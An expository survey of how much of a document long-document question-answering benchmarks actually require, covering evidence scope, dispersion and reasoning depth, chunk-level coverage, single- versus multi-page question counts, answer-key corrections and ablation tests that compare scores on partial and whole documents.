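*Office Comprehension Benchmark* tests whether each table question needs its table. A language model tries to answer the question with no document, with the document minus the target table, and with the text but no tables. If it answers correctly in any of these conditions, the question is discarded. This filter removes questions that a model can answer from general knowledge or from another page, which makes the benchmark a better test of table reading. It also selects for questions whose evidence lies in one place. The benchmark puts the remaining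 questions in a track called File Fidelity, which is meant to test how accurately a system perceives a file's contents, and has a separate track for expert analysis.

To make a reader use more of the report, an editor has to write a different question. For example, the editor could ask for research spending as a percentage of operating profit, excluding one-off gains. A reader would then need the £14 million of research spending from page 61, the £48 million operating profit from page 3 and the £11 million one-off gain from page 112. The answer is 14/(48 − 11), or about 38%. The editor has to look at all three pages to write this question and its new answer.

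*UniDoc-Bench* shows the same thing on a larger scale. Its questions need an average of 2.15 pieces of evidence, each a passage, a table or an image. Peng and colleagues achieved this before any rewriting, by giving the question-writing model groups of passages, tables and figures that mention the same people, products or organisations, sometimes from different documents. The later rewriting had to preserve the original answer, so it had little room to add evidence. But we can't infer much from this average about how much of a document a question requires, because a table and the paragraph beneath it count as two pieces.

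## How can one measure how much of a document a question needs?

A count of pieces of evidence, like the one for *UniDoc-Bench*, doesn't measure how long they are or how far apart they are. Other researchers compare the evidence with the whole document, mostly by measuring evidence scope (the share of the document that the evidence makes up) and evidence dispersion (how widely the evidence is spread through the document).

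### Scope and dispersion as judgements

Designers used to describe a long-document benchmark mainly by the length of its input. Goldman, Jacovi and colleagues (2024), in *Is It Really Long Context if All You Need Is Retrieval?*, argued that length describes difficulty poorly because it groups very different tasks together. Summarising a book and finding a company's 2015 earnings in a financial report can involve equally long inputs, but the summary draws on the whole book, while the earnings are in one line of the report. When such tasks are grouped together, people extend conclusions about one kind to the other.

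Goldman and colleagues proposed describing tasks by their scope (the minimum amount of information needed) and dispersion (how hard that information is to find). Information is harder to find when its wording or context obscures it, when it is mixed with text the reader doesn't need, or when it appears in fewer places.

Their examples are questions about the Wikipedia article on New York City. Asking for the city's population is low in both scope and dispersion. Counting the syllables in the article requires every word, but nothing is hard to find, so scope is high and dispersion is low. Asking whether the mayor was elected before or after Hurricane Sandy requires facts from at least two places, which raises dispersion. The question "What makes the city a prominent place on the world stage?" is high in both.

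Goldman and colleagues gave no formulas because they wanted a vocabulary that would suit many kinds of task. They placed existing benchmarks on a chart using what they called subjective judgement, and concluded that few tasks were high on both properties. They added that tasks low on both are still relevant and useful, since many everyday uses consist of looking something up.

Some later benchmark makers also relied on judgement. *CRAwLeR* (2026), a benchmark for finding passages in legal texts, rates its own datasets low on scope and high on dispersion. *LongBench Pro* (2026) labels each type of task "Full" if it requires combining evidence from several distant places, and "Partial" if it mainly relies on local passages. The question of whether the pump maker's operating profit rose, excluding one-off gains, would be "Full" by this definition, although answering it requires only two of the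 report's 120 pages.

### Two formulas and a count of steps

Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Context Length*, turned scope and dispersion into numbers:

Scope = S / L

Dispersion = (H − S) / (L − S)

Dispersion is the share of a document's unneeded text that lies between the first and last pieces of evidence, or (H − S)/(L − S). Here L is the number of tokens in the document, S is the number of tokens of evidence, and H is the number of tokens from the start of the first evidence passage to the end of the last. Dispersion is zero when the evidence is in one block.

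They added a third property, reasoning depth, the length of the longest chain of dependent steps from the evidence to the answer. To say which of two films came out first, a reader looks up two dates and compares them. The depth is two rather than three because neither lookup depends on the other.

The pump maker's report has 50,000 tokens. Suppose question A, on research spending, needs one table of 400 tokens. Question B, on profit without one-off gains, needs two passages of 200 tokens that start at tokens 1,000 and 45,000. Question C, on whether the debt plan is realistic, needs ten sections of 2,000 tokens each, the first at the very start of the report and the last at the very end. For question B, the evidence runs from token 1,000 to token 45,199, so H is 44,200 and

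Dispersion = (44,200 − 400) / (50,000 − 400) ≈ 0.88

| Question | Evidence tokens | Scope | Dispersion | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: research spending | 400 | 0.008 | 0 | 1 |
| B: profit without one-off gains | 400 | 0.008 | 0.88 | 3 |
| C: is the debt plan realistic? | 20,000 | 0.4 | 1 | No agreed answer to work back from |

Questions A and B have the same scope and differ only in dispersion and depth. Question B has a depth of three because the reader has to look up the figures, subtract the gain and compare the result with the previous year.

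These formulas are narrower than the original ideas. Dispersion no longer covers obscure wording or repetition, so question A would get the same value if the table were badly labelled. Scope is now a share instead of an amount. If the pump maker added 50,000 tokens of appendices, the scope of question A would halve, even though the reader would need the same table.

### What the measures predict

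Qin and colleagues built the LURCH benchmark to see how these properties relate to scores. They started with 323,040 questions from 26 sources and kept 6,550 from 17 sources, with documents of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. If the evidence was already marked in a source, they used those marks. Otherwise, they used a language model to select candidate passages and expanded each one to the full paragraph or table. They kept a question only if a model could answer it correctly three times from those passages alone.

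The median scope is 0.66%, or about 680 tokens in a document of median length (103,000 tokens). Only 11% of the questions have all their evidence in one block, but this doesn't show how common such questions are in document benchmarks, because the team left out sources that mainly ask for single facts. The more informative result is that most of the remaining questions still need less than 1% of the text.

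Four models answered every question three times: GPT-5.6 Luna from OpenAI, Gemini 3.8 Flash from Google, and two open models from Alibaba's Qwen family. Their average score was about 85%. Qin and colleagues then fitted a regression, which estimates how each property relates to the score while the others stay the same:

expected score = σ(a + b + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₃x₃ + β₄x₄)

Here a depends on the question's source and b on the model. The x values are the logarithms of document length, scope, dispersion and depth, rescaled to have the same spread. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) keeps the prediction between 0 and 1. The team used the fitted formula to calculate how the score changes when a property goes from the 25th to the 75th percentile among questions from the same source.

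| Property | Change in score (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence scope | −2.14 | −3.07 to −1.20 |
| Document length | −1.66 | −2.49 to −0.83 |
| Reasoning depth | −1.60 | −2.35 to −0.85 |
| Evidence dispersion | −1.10 | −1.84 to −0.36 |

All four intervals exclude zero, so the changes are unlikely to be due to chance, but they are only about one to two points. The effect of depth is probably larger than it looks, because in eight of the sources the 25th and 75th percentiles are the same and count as no change. In the other nine, the change for depth is −3.02 points.

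The three new properties also add little to predictions, reducing the error by 0.58% when added to a formula that already includes the source, the model and the length. Knowing only which source a question comes from reduces the error by 4.51% compared with a constant guess. The result for scope doesn't hold for every model, since Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 1.55 points higher on questions with more evidence.

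Score differences are larger when questions are high or low on two properties at once. Questions in the lowest third of their source on both scope and dispersion scored 3.6 points above average, and those in the highest third on both scored 2.9 points below. This gap of 6.5 points stays between 6.1 and 7.2 when any one source is left out. The lowest scores, 8.0 points below average, were on questions with both high dispersion and high depth, but that result depends heavily on SciTrek, which asks for counts and comparisons across scientific articles and supplied 62% of those questions. Among questions with high dispersion, greater depth is associated with scores 6.7 points lower if SciTrek is included and 0.8 points lower if it isn't.

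In LURCH, local questions also get harder as documents get longer, but less so than questions with high dispersion. Going from a fairly short to a fairly long document is associated with a loss of 1.13 points for low-dispersion questions and 2.01 points for high-dispersion ones, a difference of 0.88 points (interval 0.32 to 1.45). The pattern for scope is similar, with losses of 0.75 points for low-scope questions and 1.64 points for high-scope ones.

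Qin and colleagues describe this as a sharp decline for dispersed evidence and relative stability for localised evidence. The direction seems sound, but "sharp" seems too strong for two points. "Low" dispersion is also relative to the source and doesn't mean that the evidence is in a single passage, so the figures don't isolate local-evidence questions. And because scope is a share, the longer of two documents with the same scope also has more evidence. The team repeated the analysis with the number of evidence tokens instead of the share, and the differences were in the same direction.

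### Weak points in the measures

Dispersion depends only on the amount of evidence and the positions of the outermost passages. For example, the question about research spending as a percentage of profit without one-off gains needs the two passages for question B and the table on page 61. The table lies between those passages, so H stays the same and S rises to 800. Dispersion falls slightly, from 0.883 to 0.882, even though the reader also has to find the table.

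In *DocScope*, Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared several ways to describe how evidence is spread through a document. Their benchmark has 1,124 questions on 273 documents averaging 51 pages, and human annotators marked the evidence for each question. Accuracy dropped substantially as the largest gap between neighbouring evidence pages widened and as the evidence split into more clusters. It also tended to fall as the average distance between evidence pages grew. Accuracy varied less regularly with the number of evidence pages, and whether the evidence came early or late in the document made no clear difference.

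These alternatives can rank the same questions in opposite orders. Question B has two clusters 43,800 tokens apart. Question C has ten clusters, which are only about 3,300 tokens apart if its sections are evenly spaced. Question B is therefore harder when measured by largest gap, but question C is harder when measured by number of clusters. Feng and colleagues looked at each measure separately, so their charts don't show which one matters when the others stay the same. Questions with many clusters necessarily have many evidence pages too.

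The quality of the marked evidence matters at least as much as the formula. For LURCH, the model that picked out passages was told to include any sentence "even tangentially related" to the question. The later check showed that the passages were enough to answer the question, but not that each one was necessary. Suppose the table for question A starts at token 25,000, and the model also marks a 100-token remark about research at token 1,000, in the chair's letter. Scope hardly changes, from 0.008 to 0.010, but dispersion rises from 0 to 0.48. The question would then count as fairly dispersed, even though the evidence it needs is local. Unnecessary passages like this may partly explain why so few LURCH questions have their evidence in one block.

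Reasoning depth is also uncertain, because two language models can count different numbers of steps for the same question. Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra each worked out the steps from the evidence to the answer, and they assigned the same depth to 65.6% of the questions. Their depths differed by two or more steps on only 2.8%, but most depths are small, so a difference of one step matters. Two people compared the models' steps for 40 questions. One found both versions acceptable in 38 cases, and the other preferred Gemini's in 14 and GPT's in three. Qin and colleagues used Gemini's depths throughout.

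Even perfect measurements would not show what makes a question hard, because LURCH compares different questions, and those with scattered evidence may also have harder vocabulary, trickier arithmetic or less clear wording. Qin and colleagues present their results as associations and suggest that future work change the surrounding text while keeping the evidence fixed.

### Changing the text around the evidence

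In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) took short problems, put all the evidence in one block at the start and the question at the end, and inserted irrelevant text in between. With about 30,000 tokens of input, Llama 3.1-8B could still recite the evidence and question exactly for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems from the MMLU benchmark, but its accuracy in solving them fell by 24.2%. A question can therefore get much harder in a longer document even when all its evidence is in one place and the model can find it.

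The effect varied widely between models. With 30,000 tokens of blank space as filler, GPT-4o lost 1.0 point on the same benchmark and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 lost 67.6. These models are much older than the ones tested on LURCH, so the results don't contradict the small losses found there.

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion with small open models. Liu hid a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in up to 32,000 tokens of other text and asked for the code. When the other text was neutral, such as random words, one model with 1.5 billion parameters was right at least 96% of the time. When it consisted of sentences of the same form as the hidden one, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%, even though the length, scope and dispersion were identical.

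Most of that loss came from sentences that gave a different code for the same river. In texts of up to 2,048 tokens, accuracy was at least 97% without such sentences and between 25% and 52% with at least one. But the text doesn't identify which code is correct, so the question is ambiguous in the same way as "What is the total in this table?" asked about a report with 80 tables. The experiment is better evidence about ambiguous questions than about passages that only resemble the right one.

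A code-finding test also doesn't settle whether length alone lowers accuracy, because finding a code takes no reasoning, while the problems that Du and colleagues used have to be solved. Liu also found that about 4,000 tokens of blank space lowered one model's accuracy on MMLU from 59.1% to 36.0%.

In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, Jain and Velingker (2026) gave models a list of about 26,000 random strings of letters and asked for the only five consecutive strings in alphabetical order. Claude Opus 4.6 found them 97% of the time. When the researchers scattered eight decoys through the list, each in alphabetical order except for one swapped pair, accuracy fell to 1%. With the decoys clustered near the right answer, it was 98%. The position of similar but wrong passages can therefore affect accuracy a great deal, and neither scope nor dispersion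 accounts for it.

In another version of the task, the model had to find the longest ordered run without being told its length. The correct answer was still the same five strings, but Opus 4.6 found it only 23% of the time, because it had to rule out a longer run anywhere else. Much of this difficulty comes from the output limit, which was 16,000 tokens in the main tests. Reaching that limit was the most common cause of failure, and raising it improved GPT-5.4's scores.

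The definition of evidence is incomplete for searches of this kind. Suppose someone asks for the largest legal claim against the pump maker. The amount may be in a single line, but a reader has to check the rest of the report to know that no other claim is larger. The recorded scope will be close to zero if an annotator marks only that line, but close to one if the annotator marks everything the reader had to check. If the marked evidence is the entire report, S, H and L are equal and the formula for dispersion becomes 0/0.

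### Judging the document chunk by chunk

Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *ETHIC*, measured something close to scope without marking exact passages. They cut each document into chunks of up to 512 tokens and showed them one at a time to GPT-4o, which judged whether a reader must take that chunk into account to answer the question. They call the result information coverage:

coverage = (1/T) Σ M(cⱼ, q)

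A question's coverage is the share of a document's chunks that a model judges necessary to answer it. Average coverage was 9.6% for the benchmark LooGLE, 14.4% for Loong and 56.1% for ZeroSCROLLS. Lee and colleagues built their own benchmark so that its questions need nearly the whole document, and its coverage is 91.0%.

Coverage tends to be higher than scope because a chunk counts in full even if only one line of it matters. The pump maker's report has 98 chunks. The table for question A would take up one or two of them, and the passages for question B between two and four, so the two questions could get the same coverage. Coverage also doesn't depend on position, so two neighbouring chunks count the same as two at opposite ends of the report.

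Lee and colleagues acknowledge that judging each chunk alone causes errors. Suppose someone asks about the sales of the division that the chair calls "our engine of growth", and only the chair's letter identifies it as the seals division. A judge who sees the seals sales table without the letter has no reason to call the table necessary. Coverage is therefore most likely to be underestimated for questions that connect distant passages.

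To test whether coverage affects difficulty, Lee and colleagues wrote low-coverage tasks on the same texts as their high-coverage ones. GPT-4o mini did consistently better on the low-coverage tasks. Using the same texts makes this comparison fairer than one between different documents, but the tasks also differed in answer length. A low-coverage task might ask one question about a passage, while a high-coverage task asks for every character's name in a novel or a summary of every section. Models often began repeating themselves in these long answers, and Lee and colleagues did not separate the difficulty of reading more text from that of writing a longer answer.

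Listing every name in a novel, one of the tasks in ETHIC, requires the whole text but little understanding of it, as does counting how often a phrase appears in a report. Another ETHIC task, putting shuffled chapter summaries back in order, comes closer to what most people mean by understanding a book. Both tasks count as high coverage, but for books, coverage is 93.8% for listing names and 74.4% for ordering summaries.

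One can also measure how much text is needed without judging which parts are necessary. *Short-Context Dominance* (2025) takes a text, keeps only its last few tokens, and lengthens this ending until a language model correctly and confidently predicts the next word. The length at that point is the minimal context length. This works for predicting words, which often depend on what came just before. It would work badly for questions about reports, because the ending has to reach back to the evidence and so includes all the text after it. Question A, whose table is halfway through the report, would seem to need 25,000 tokens.

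### Longer documents, little more evidence

If questions needed a constant share of their documents, the evidence would grow in step with document length. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *LongForge*, checked this in seven datasets that developers use to train models on long inputs. They took 1,000 samples from each dataset and had a language model go through every chunk of the document to find the passages that the stored answer relied on. They then estimated how the number of chunks with evidence grows with the total number of chunks:

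evidence chunks ∝ (total chunks)^0.15

An exponent of 1 would mean that evidence grows in proportion to document length. With an exponent of 0.15, a document ten times as long has only about 40% more evidence (10^0.15 is about 1.41), so the share of the document used falls to about a seventh of what it was. The exponent ranged from about zero in one dataset to 0.34 in another, so none came near proportional growth. On average, answers drew on 12.1% of the chunks.

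These are training datasets, so the result may not apply to benchmarks. But people make both in similar ways, often by asking a language model to write questions about a document, and in LURCH longer documents also go weakly with a lower scope (a correlation of −0.24). The exponent also describes what the stored answers used, which may differ from what the questions needed. An answer that overlooks half the relevant passages makes the question seem to need less of the document than it does, and the same study found that about one answer in ten left out something the question asked for.

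## How many benchmark questions need more than one passage or page?

Counting the passages or pages that a question needs is cruder than measuring scope or dispersion, but researchers have done it for more benchmarks. The share of questions that need more than one passage or page ranges from almost none in older collections to more than half in some long-document benchmarks released since late 2024.

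### One sentence is often enough

*Efficient and Robust Question Answering from Minimal Context over Documents* (2018) proposed that question-answering systems read a few selected sentences instead of everything they receive. It included an early count of how many sentences SQuAD questions need. The full paragraph, which averages five sentences, was enough to answer 98% of the questions examined. Of those, 92% needed one sentence, 6% needed two and 2% needed three or more. Rajpurkar and colleagues had reported a somewhat higher share of questions that connect several sentences, 13.6%, but such counts depend on how much text a judge considers enough to answer a question.

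The result was similar for TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions with documents that average 488 sentences. The full document was enough to answer 88% of the questions, and one or two sentences were enough for 95% of those. The relevant sentences are harder to find in documents almost a hundred times as long, but answering the questions took hardly any more of them.

### 82 questions out of 17,000

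Kamalloo, Clarke and Rafiei (2023), in *Limitations of Open-Domain Question Answering Benchmarks for Document-level Reasoning*, looked for the exceptions among 3,610 Google searches from Natural Questions, 11,313 questions from TriviaQA and 2,032 from WebQuestions, which draws on Google's search suggestions. All three benchmarks are open-domain, meaning that a system receives only the question and has to search a large collection, here all of Wikipedia.

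Checking one question by hand took about five minutes, so checking all 16,955 would have taken about 1,400 hours. Kamalloo and colleagues therefore used search programs to choose which questions to check. They searched 100-word Wikipedia passages with BM25, which matches words, and with ANCE, which compares meanings. They also searched whole articles with BM25. Because articles are much longer than passages, they compared the searches by how many tokens someone would have to read, starting from the top result, to reach the answer. For example, the answer might first appear in the fortieth passage, after about 5,000 tokens, while the top result of the article search is a 3,000-token article that contains it. The article search then requires less reading, which suggests that the question might be one that no single passage can answer.

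Passage search was much better overall. Article search beat BM25 on 1,302 questions and ANCE on 841, and it beat both on only 325. The paper reports 325 as 4.5% of the questions, but its own totals give 1.9%.

One of the three researchers then examined the 325 questions and found most of them faulty. In 42.5% of cases, the stored answer was wrong or incomplete. For example, the stored number of Champions League titles for the football club PSG was 46, when the right answer was 0. In another 32.3%, the question itself was flawed. One was about the first round of the "March Madness" basketball tournament but didn't include the year or specify the men's or women's event. The remaining 82 questions (25.2%) required document-level reasoning, which for Kamalloo and colleagues includes understanding an article's main topic or its structure.

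They illustrated the idea with a question of their own: "In which year was the word panache added to English?" Far down the Wikipedia article on the play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, a reader learns that the play introduced the word into English. The date of the play, 1897, is in the opening paragraph. (The inference is a loose one, since a French play can't give English a word until English speakers have seen or read it.)

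The 82 questions are about 0.5% of the total, but this is a lower bound because nobody inspected the other 16,630 questions, and some of them may need a whole article too. In this comparison, a search succeeds once it reaches text containing the stored answer, even if that text doesn't support the answer. If passage search had quickly found an unrelated passage containing "1897", the panache question would not have become a candidate. The comparison would also have missed any question on which both kinds of search did equally badly.

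The open-domain setting lowers the count further. Wikipedia repeats many facts, so a question that needs two paragraphs of one article may need only one sentence of another. Kamalloo and colleagues note that the need for document-level reasoning comes from how documents are written, not from how questions are phrased. If systems had been given only one article, more of the same questions might have required several parts of it.

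Some evidence suggests that the 82 questions are unusual. When Kamalloo and colleagues gradually lengthened the passages from 50 to 1,000 words, search got worse on Natural Questions as a whole but better on these questions. However, they had selected the questions because article search did well on them, so some improvement was likely anyway. They also tested systems that search and then answer. Two strong systems that read passages answered 17.9% of the selected questions correctly, compared with about 50% of Natural Questions. A simpler system scored 14.9% with article search and 11.9% with passage search, a difference of only two or three answers. The questions are clearly hard, but it is much less certain that searching by article would solve the problem.

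### Counts for long documents

Long-document benchmarks often list the pages each answer needs. *MMLONGBENCH-DOC* (Ma, Zang and colleagues, 2024) has 1,082 newly written or revised questions on 135 documents averaging 47.5 pages. It counts a page as evidence only if the answer requires something on it. By that rule, 494 questions need one page and 365 need several. The other 223 have no answer in the document, and a model should decline to answer them.

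Ma and colleagues deliberately raised the share of multi-page questions. They took 76 of the documents from older benchmarks, whose questions mostly needed one page, so they told their annotators to concentrate on multi-page and unanswerable questions when adding new ones. The share is therefore weak evidence of what people ask in practice. Tito and colleagues had found that annotators wrote unnatural questions when forced to use several pages, but multi-page questions can be natural. In one of the new questions, someone at point J on a campus map asks for the nearest coffee shop. The map is on page 18 and a table with the shop's name is on page 30.

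Later teams used language models to produce more of these questions. For *LongDocURL* (2024), Deng, Yuan and colleagues used models such as GPT-4o to write 2,325 questions on 396 documents, and people then checked and corrected the questions. For *DocScope*, Feng and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write questions about information-dense parts of documents, and human annotators supplied the answers.

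The table adds figures from the survey by Tong and colleagues for other benchmarks. DUDE contains questions on many kinds of short documents, and M-LongDoc covers documents of more than 200 pages. MMDocIR and MultiDocR mainly test retrieval. The last row covers a corrected version of MMLongBench-Doc.

| Benchmark | First release | Average pages | One page | Several pages | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
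| MP-DocVQA | December 2022 | 8.3 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| SlideVQA | January 2023 | 20.0 | 86.1% | 13.9% | 0% |
| DUDE | May 2023 | 5.7 | 85.2% | 2.1% | 12.7% |
| MMLongBench-Doc | July 2024 | 47.5 | 45.7% | 33.7% | 20.6% |
| M-LongDoc | November 2024 | 210.8 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| LongDocURL | December 2024 | 85.6 | 47.0% | 52.9% | 0.1% |
| MMDocIR | January 2025 | 65.1 | 81.1% | 18.9% | 0% |
| DocScope | May 2026 | 51.3 | 35.3% | 57.7% | 6.9% |
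| MultiDocR | May 2026 | Searches a collection | 56.2% | 43.8% | 0% |
| MMLongBench-Doc-V2 | August 2026 | Not stated | 46.3% | 33.9% | 19.8% |

The share of multi-page questions has risen, but unevenly. It was at most 14% in the benchmarks from 2022 and 2023, and it is above half in LongDocURL and DocScope. But M-LongDoc, which has the longest documents in the table, has only single-page questions, and four in five questions in MMDocIR need only one page. The table may also exaggerate the trend, because a team that worked hard to write multi-page questions has more reason to publish their share. Tong and colleagues list 55 benchmarks, and for most of them they could record only whether multi-page questions occur.

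The older collections are also much larger. MP-DocVQA, SlideVQA and DUDE together have about 102,000 questions, of which fewer than 3% need several pages. MMLongBench-Doc, LongDocURL and DocScope together have about 4,500 questions.

### Which pages count as evidence

Some questions that count as multi-page can be answered from one page. Ma and colleagues found examples of these "false cross-page questions" in SlideVQA, whose makers linked slides that mention the same person or thing and wrote questions that follow the links. A single slide deck has few such links, so a reader can often skip a step and answer from one slide.

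LongDocURL may have a similar problem. Most models did better on its multi-page questions than on its single-page ones. On questions that involve counting, calculating or comparing, GPT-4o scored 62.8 when the evidence was on several pages and 55.7 when it was on one. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 48.6 and 35.9. Deng and colleagues explain that the answers to some questions "can be gathered from multiple pages", which makes them easier. If this means that each of those pages gives the answer, these are local-evidence questions, and the 52.9% of questions that the benchmark counts as multi-page includes some that need only one page. That figure would then not be comparable with the 33.7% in MMLongBench-Doc.

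When Deng and colleagues gave the models documents as images, they included only 30 consecutive pages around the evidence, though the documents average 86 pages. Multi-page questions in this test therefore rarely require a model to connect the beginning of a long document with its end.

### What the 2026 correction changed

Zhang (2026), in *MMLongBench-Doc-V2*, changed 106 of the 1,082 entries in MMLongBench-Doc. The changes matter more for the answer key than for the mix of questions, which stayed almost the same. In the corrected version, 496 questions have evidence on one page, 363 have evidence on several pages, and 212 have no evidence pages, though Zhang elsewhere gives the number of unanswerable questions as 208.

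In 26 cases the stored answer was wrong. One gave the 2017 change in Amazon's allowance for returned goods as 60.3% rather than −60.3%. Another 16 answers were incomplete. Zhang reworded 38 questions that were broken or had two defensible readings, such as one about a company's "total debt" that didn't specify whether to include leases. Fourteen questions were marked unanswerable even though the document contained the answer, and two had stored answers that the document didn't support. Zhang removed one duplicate and the last ten questions, which no system could have answered because the benchmark's makers had mistakenly replaced the document with a different file.

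The original answer key was inconsistent on questions about things that aren't there. If someone asks how many cats are on a page without cats, one could answer "0" or say that the question has no answer. The key used "0" for 14 such questions and "not answerable" for 56 questions that began with "how many", some of them worded almost identically. A model that always chose the same one of these answers could not score well on all of them. Zhang now accepts both answers for 14 questions where the page or picture exists and the thing is plainly absent from it.

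The scoring also changed. The original method extracted a short answer and compared it with the key character by character, so "1,358,000" did not match "1358000". In the new version, a language model judges whether the answer and the key mean the same thing. Scores from the two versions are therefore not comparable.

Zhang found these 106 errors by reviewing questions that one system had answered confidently without getting credit, and about 95 further disputes over counts and lists remain unresolved, so the corrections don't give an error rate for the benchmark. Systems that tend to agree with that one will gain most from the corrected answer key. Still, errors of this kind matter more as models improve, because a weak model would have missed the question anyway. Zhang also changed the recorded evidence pages in 27 cases, so the split between single-page and multi-page questions depends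 on labels that contain mistakes.

### What page counts miss

Whether a question counts as multi-page can depend on the document's layout. If the pump maker's table of research spending ran from page 61 to page 62, a question that compared its first and last rows would count as multi-page. With a slightly smaller typeface, the same question would need only one page. A question that connects page 3 with page 112 also counts as multi-page, and only evidence dispersion distinguishes it from the question about the table.

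The label also doesn't show what share of the document a question needs. Alonso and Lapata (2026), in *A Table Is Worth 64 Tokens*, used questions about financial documents from two benchmarks, FinLongDocQA and MultiHiertt. In their FinLongDocQA sample, every question needs two or three pages, most often two, and the typical document has about 100. In MultiHiertt, a typical question needs one page of a four-page document. The typical multi-page question therefore needs about 2% of the pages, while the typical single-page question needs 25%. MMLongBench-Doc is closer to FinLongDocQA, since 71% of its multi-page questions need exactly two pages.

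A question with its evidence on one page can still require knowledge of the rest of the document. LongDocURL includes 695 tasks in which a model must locate something, such as the section title that best fits a description. The right title may be on one page, but a reader has to know what the other sections cover to be sure it fits best. About 320 of these tasks count as single-page. In the retrieval benchmark CMDR-Bench, according to Tong and colleagues, even finding the right page requires context from other pages.

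Unanswerable questions are the extreme case because they have no evidence pages. For example, MMLongBench-Doc has a question about the main colour of the Tsinghua campus bicycle, which the document doesn't give. A reader can confirm that the colour is missing only by looking through the whole document. But a model that declines whenever it is unsure gets the same credit without doing so, so a right answer is weak evidence of thorough reading.

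A lookup can also be difficult because the document is long. Page 61 of the pump maker's report may contain the full answer to a question about research spending, but the report may also give research figures for earlier years and for each division. Ma and colleagues designed their single-page questions mainly to test whether a model can find the right place. Almost all the models they tested did best when the evidence was in the first few pages and got worse as it came later. Some of that decline may instead be due to illegible small print, because several models could accept only a few images and Ma and colleagues had to merge many pages into each one.

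### Separate scores

Ma and colleagues report separate scores for single-page, multi-page and unanswerable questions. GPT-4o, the best model in their tests, scored 54.5% on single-page questions and 41.5% on multi-page ones. They write that every model did better on single-page questions, but their results show four models doing slightly better on multi-page ones. These exceptions mean little because all four models scored under 8% on both kinds.

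Deng and colleagues also separate the two kinds, except in the locating tasks. Feng and colleagues plot accuracy against the number of evidence pages, but their main table separates accuracy only for answerable and unanswerable questions. Readers of all three papers are most likely to quote the single overall score.

A model's average score depends on the benchmark's mix of single-page and multi-page questions. If GPT-4o kept its single-page and multi-page scores from MMLongBench-Doc, it would average about 54% on answerable questions with DUDE's mix and about 46% with DocScope's.

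Unanswerable questions can reverse a ranking. When Ma and colleagues gave models the pages as images, Claude 3 Opus beat Gemini 1.5 Pro on both single-page questions (25.6% to 21.1%) and multi-page questions (13.8% to 11.1%). But Gemini declined to answer far more often and scored 69.2% on the unanswerable questions, compared with Claude's 7.6%. As a result, Gemini had the higher overall accuracy, 28.2% to Claude's 17.4%.

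## What happens to scores when the reader sees only part of the document?

Researchers can also test how much of a document a model needs to answer a benchmark's questions by removing most of the document. Suppose a model scores 80% when it receives whole reports and still scores 80% when it receives only one page of each. The model may well have understood the whole reports when it had them, but the 80% is no evidence that it did, because it gets the same score without the other pages.

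A fall in the score is harder to interpret. It shows that the reader needed something in the missing text to answer the question, but that may be just one more page, as with the question about the pump maker's profit without one-off gains.

An average score can also hide a large drop on one type of question. If only ten questions in a hundred need several parts of a report, cutting each report down to the page with the answer lowers a model's score by at most ten percentage points, even if all ten become unanswerable.

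### Four conditions

The comparison is most informative when the same model answers the same questions under four conditions.

| What the model receives | What it needs to answer correctly |
|---|---|
| Question only | A lucky guess, general knowledge or a memory of the document from training |
| Question and gold pages | The ability to read and interpret the evidence |
| Question and retrieved pages | A successful search, and the ability to ignore wrong pages that came with the right ones |
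| Question and whole document | The ability to find the evidence among all the pages and interpret it |

The difference between the gold-page and question-only scores shows how much the score improves when the reader sees the evidence. If it is small, the benchmark hardly tests reading. The difference between the gold-page and retrieved-page scores shows how much an imperfect search lowers the score, including any effect of confusion from irrelevant pages.

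The most direct way to check claims about whole-document understanding is to compare scores with the whole document to scores with only the gold pages. The other pages could help a reader, for example by defining a term or correcting a table. If they do, scores should be higher with the whole document. If scores are the same or lower, either the other pages didn't help or the extra text did at least as much harm as good.

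Guessing complicates these comparisons, so it helps to subtract the question-only score:

share kept = (score with part − score with question only) / (score with whole − score with question only)

On a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing gives about 25%. A model that scores 85% with the whole document and 55% with one page keeps (55 − 25)/(85 − 25), or half, of its gain over guessing when it sees only that page.

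### Reading tests without the reading

Psychologists made such comparisons with people long before anyone made them with language models. In the Gray Oral Reading Test, which helps to identify children with reading difficulties, children read short stories aloud and answer questions about them. Keenan and Betjemann (2006), in *Comprehending the Gray Oral Reading Test without Reading It*, gave people the questions from the third edition without the stories. People did better than chance on 56 of the 65 questions (86%), and on about 16 of those, more than three quarters of the answers were correct.

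How easy a question was without its story also predicted performance on the normal test better than other indicators of reading skill did. On the questions that didn't need the story, children with a reading disability did as well as other children, so those questions could not help identify them, a clear case of what Messick called irrelevant easiness.

The publisher has since replaced the comprehension questions with open-ended ones in a later edition, described in PAR's *GORT-5*. The publisher says this format "ensures" that the questions depend on the passage, and PAR cites studies of the new questions. Open-ended questions prevent children from guessing correctly from a list of options, but a child who already knows the answer can still give it without relying on the passage.

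Another group of experiments kept all the text but broke the connections within it. In a cloze test, readers fill in words deleted at regular intervals, and many researchers took the score as a measure of how well the reader understood the whole passage. Shanahan, Kamil and Tobin (1982), in *Cloze as a Measure of Intersentential Comprehension*, put the sentences in random order. If readers used one sentence to fill a gap in another, this should have lowered their scores, but scores on the scrambled and original passages did not differ significantly.

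A weakness of the experiment was that Shanahan and colleagues had lengthened or shortened sentences to make each one's word count a multiple of five. William Henk objected that this editing probably disturbed the links between sentences, so the scrambling may have had less left to disrupt.

In *The Cloze Procedure and Intersentential Comprehension in College-Level German* (1988), Markham repeated the test without editing the sentences. The normal version had a gap at every eighth word, and gaps in the scrambled version could be seven to nine words apart. Students filled in 34.0% of the missing words exactly with the sentences in order and 31.0% with them scrambled. When synonyms also counted, the scores were 62.5% and 59.7%. Neither difference was significant. Markham also moved five sentences from each passage into an unrelated one. Students restored 23.9% of the missing words in these sentences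 in the original passage and 21.5% in the unrelated one. This difference was not significant either.

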